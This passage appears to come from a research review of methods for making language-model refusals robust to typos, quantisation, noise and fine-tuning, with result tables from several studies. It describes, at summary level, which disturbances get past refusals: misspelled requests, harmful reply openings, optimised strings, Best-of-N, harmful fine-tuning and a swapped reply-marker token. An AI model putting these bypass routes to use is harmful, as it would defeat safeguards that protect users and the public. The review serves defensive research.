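The method is too slow to train refusal from scratch, so Liu and colleagues first gave Llama 3 8B ordinary safety training for 100 steps, then ran a short zeroth-order stage that updated only the layers most sensitive to noise. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench after each stage and, in the last column, the original model's average accuracy on 11 general tasks. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

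| Disturbance | Original | After ordinary training | After zeroth-order stage | Original model's task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 67.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 56.0% |
| Weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 59.9% |
| Activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% | 56.9% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. The zeroth-order stage added at most 2.4 points, or about seven requests out of 300, which could be chance. With a second judge, Llama Guard 3, the gain was larger when both weights and activations used 4 bits, from 25.0% to 17.7%. The extra stage added 13% to the training time.

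The last column shows that most of the disturbances that weakened refusal also lowered accuracy on general tasks by 8 to 12 points, which fits the null account that they cause general damage. But storing only the weights in 4 bits nearly doubled the attack success rate while lowering accuracy by just 2.5 points, so refusal can sometimes fail when other abilities are mostly intact.

### Does resistance to noise help with typed text?

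Random noise and typos can have very different effects even when they move the internal state by the same distance. Suppose refusal depends on how far a d-dimensional state extends along one direction. Random noise of length ε typically shifts the state along that direction by about ε/√d, while a disturbance of the same length aimed against refusal shifts it by ε. Llama 3 8B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions, so the aimed disturbance shifts it about 64 times as far. The effect of a typo in an alarming word is probably somewhere in between. Resistance to random noise therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to typos. Training against the worst disturbance offers more protection, but only against disturbances no larger than those allowed in training.

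There is little direct evidence on whether changing internal representations or pretraining protects fine-tuned behaviour from small perturbations. Vega and colleagues found that adversarial training on added strings protected less well against lighter noise. Irpan and colleagues tested activation matching only on wrapped prompts. The fix for Hindi-English phonetic spelling used respelled requests in training.

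Sheshadri et al. and Zou et al. have released their trained models, so testing whether their internal robustness carries over to typed text would require no new training. An experimenter could give each model and its original version the same harmful and harmless requests, with and without typos. If typos caused the trained version to lose fewer refusals, and both versions understood the misspelled harmless requests equally well, the robustness would have carried over.

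### Teaching values during pretraining

If safety fine-tuning fails because its examples are too narrow, adding examples of safe behaviour to the much broader pretraining data might help. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether pretraining can change a model's dispositions at all. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the data contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

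The models then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
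| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect persisted after later training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with added positive documents chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents lowered average ability by 2 to 4 points. These rates are averages over eight prompt formats, some with small changes in wording, so the result doesn't depend on one format. But choosing between two written options is much easier than recognising a harmful request with misspelled words.

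### Safety judgements inside the training text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge text as it reads and writes. They split pretraining documents into passages of about 100 words and inserted a label after each one, marking it as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe content. The text ended after an unsafe label. Fine-tuning used the same format, so the model judged the user's request before replying, then each part of its own reply.

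The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It was more robust to harmful reply openings and optimised strings than both an ordinary model with similar safety fine-tuning and SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pretraining data. The most useful comparison was with a model that learned to make the judgements only during fine-tuning. It caught 80% of unsafe replies, compared with 91% for the model that also learned them in pretraining, which wrongly flagged slightly more safe replies. Judgements learned in pretraining were also harder to remove through further training on harmful examples. This protection partly depended on the provider's control of training and prompts. Without that control, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

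Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to test whether safe data is enough. A model with 135 million parameters learned facts such as which drug causes heart failure, but saw no text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug to cause it. The model could still work backwards from the effect to the drug. When given the opening of its reply, it answered 31% of the harmful questions, compared with 8% for a model trained on the same facts with safety judgements. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated harmful answers, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

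Judging the reply as well as the request could help a model handle typos. If a misspelled word hides the harm in a request, the model may still recognise that harm in its own answer, which is usually spelled correctly. However, the pretraining text came from a collection filtered for quality, so it probably contained little messy writing. The study did not test misspelled requests.

### Values and refusals respond to different training

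In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared values and refusals in the same models. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, an imagined assistant comments on the text in light of a constitution, a written set of principles. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Two controls had no reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from harmful documents. The other models received reflections throughout pretraining, in its final stage, or both. The first two groups learned from the same tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. All the models then had the same fine-tuning, in which 10% of the examples concerned safety.

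Early reflections had the largest effect on values. In moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, these gaps were only about 2 and 4 points.

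Jailbreak robustness followed a different pattern. All the models with reflections outperformed the controls, but late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. The researchers also varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. Attack success fell sharply with the first examples but only modestly beyond a 5% share, and value scores barely changed throughout. Pretraining therefore largely determined the models' values, while resistance to jailbreaks also depended on safety fine-tuning. If all the safety examples are similar, adding more may not help with unfamiliar input, as the coverage account predicts.

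Models normally see a special token before the assistant's reply. When Minder and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary word "assistant" during testing, jailbreak robustness collapsed in every model, while values barely changed. This is close to the pattern the hypothesis predicts, since a small change in format undid the refusals. However, users can't normally make this change, and it affects the marker for the reply, not the spelling of the request.

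The contrast may also partly reflect how the researchers measured each behaviour. They scored values by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, whereas for most jailbreaks they counted a success if any of five sampled replies was harmful. The second measure would pick up a small shift towards compliance more easily.

Further training on chemistry material also weakened refusal, raising the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this, but mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Early training on values can therefore make a model's choices more robust without making its refusals equally robust.

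The two pretraining studies had different results on timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the positive documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the model made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13%. Those documents showed AI systems making the kind of choice the test measured. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less similar to their training text, which may be why early exposure mattered more in their study.

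### Reasoning about a safety policy before answering

Deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024) trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This could help with typos if the model restates the request in standard spelling and applies the rules to that restatement. But longer reasoning doesn't reliably repair misspelled input, since it increased the damage from typos in GPT-5.4 and only slightly reduced it in Claude Opus 4.5.

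OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series models, and the Best-of-N attack also worked on one of them, o1. So the method doesn't stop every altered request, but this result doesn't show whether it makes refusal more robust to a few ordinary typos. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* both leave combining their methods with deliberative alignment to future work.

Results from other kinds of reasoning are weak evidence about reasoning over safety policies. Gu and colleagues found that four reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave harmful answers at elevated rates even without noise, but these models had learned to reason about problems in general. ShallowDefend, which adds an assessment and a decision before the reply, is closer to reasoning over safety policies, but it made models refuse many more harmless requests.

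A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same requests, but teach only one to reason about the policy. Both would then receive clean and misspelled versions of new harmful and harmless requests. The reasoning would help explain any failures by showing whether the model misread the request or understood it and misapplied the policy. No such test with typos or dialect appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

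The next table compares the methods. The gains come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods against each other.

| Method | What the tests disturbed | Gain | Cost | Typos or dialect tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Requests and reply openings | Success of optimised strings fell from 19.7% to 0.9% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 3.9% after refusal training alone | Nine times the computation of refusal training, and 2.5 points of MMLU accuracy | No |
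| Circuit breakers | Requests, reply openings and internal states | Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B | 0.5 points on standard ability tests | Heavy character changes succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, and changed spacing also worked; no dialect |
| Training on activation noise | Activations in one layer | Attack success under noise fell by 7 to 35 points in instruction-tuned models | 1 to 4 points of maths accuracy | No |
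| Zeroth-order optimisation | Weights and activations | Up to 2.4 points lower attack success on HarmBench | 13% more training time | No |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Prompt format | Bad choices fell from 34% to 9% after fine-tuning | 2 to 4 points of average ability | No |
| Safety judgements in pretraining | Requests, reply openings and weights | Detection of unsafe replies rose from 80% to 91% | A label for every passage, and slightly more false alarms | No |
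| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Requests, the reply marker, internal states and weights | About 18 points fewer risky choices in the 3-billion-parameter model | Writing 2.7 billion tokens of reflections | No |
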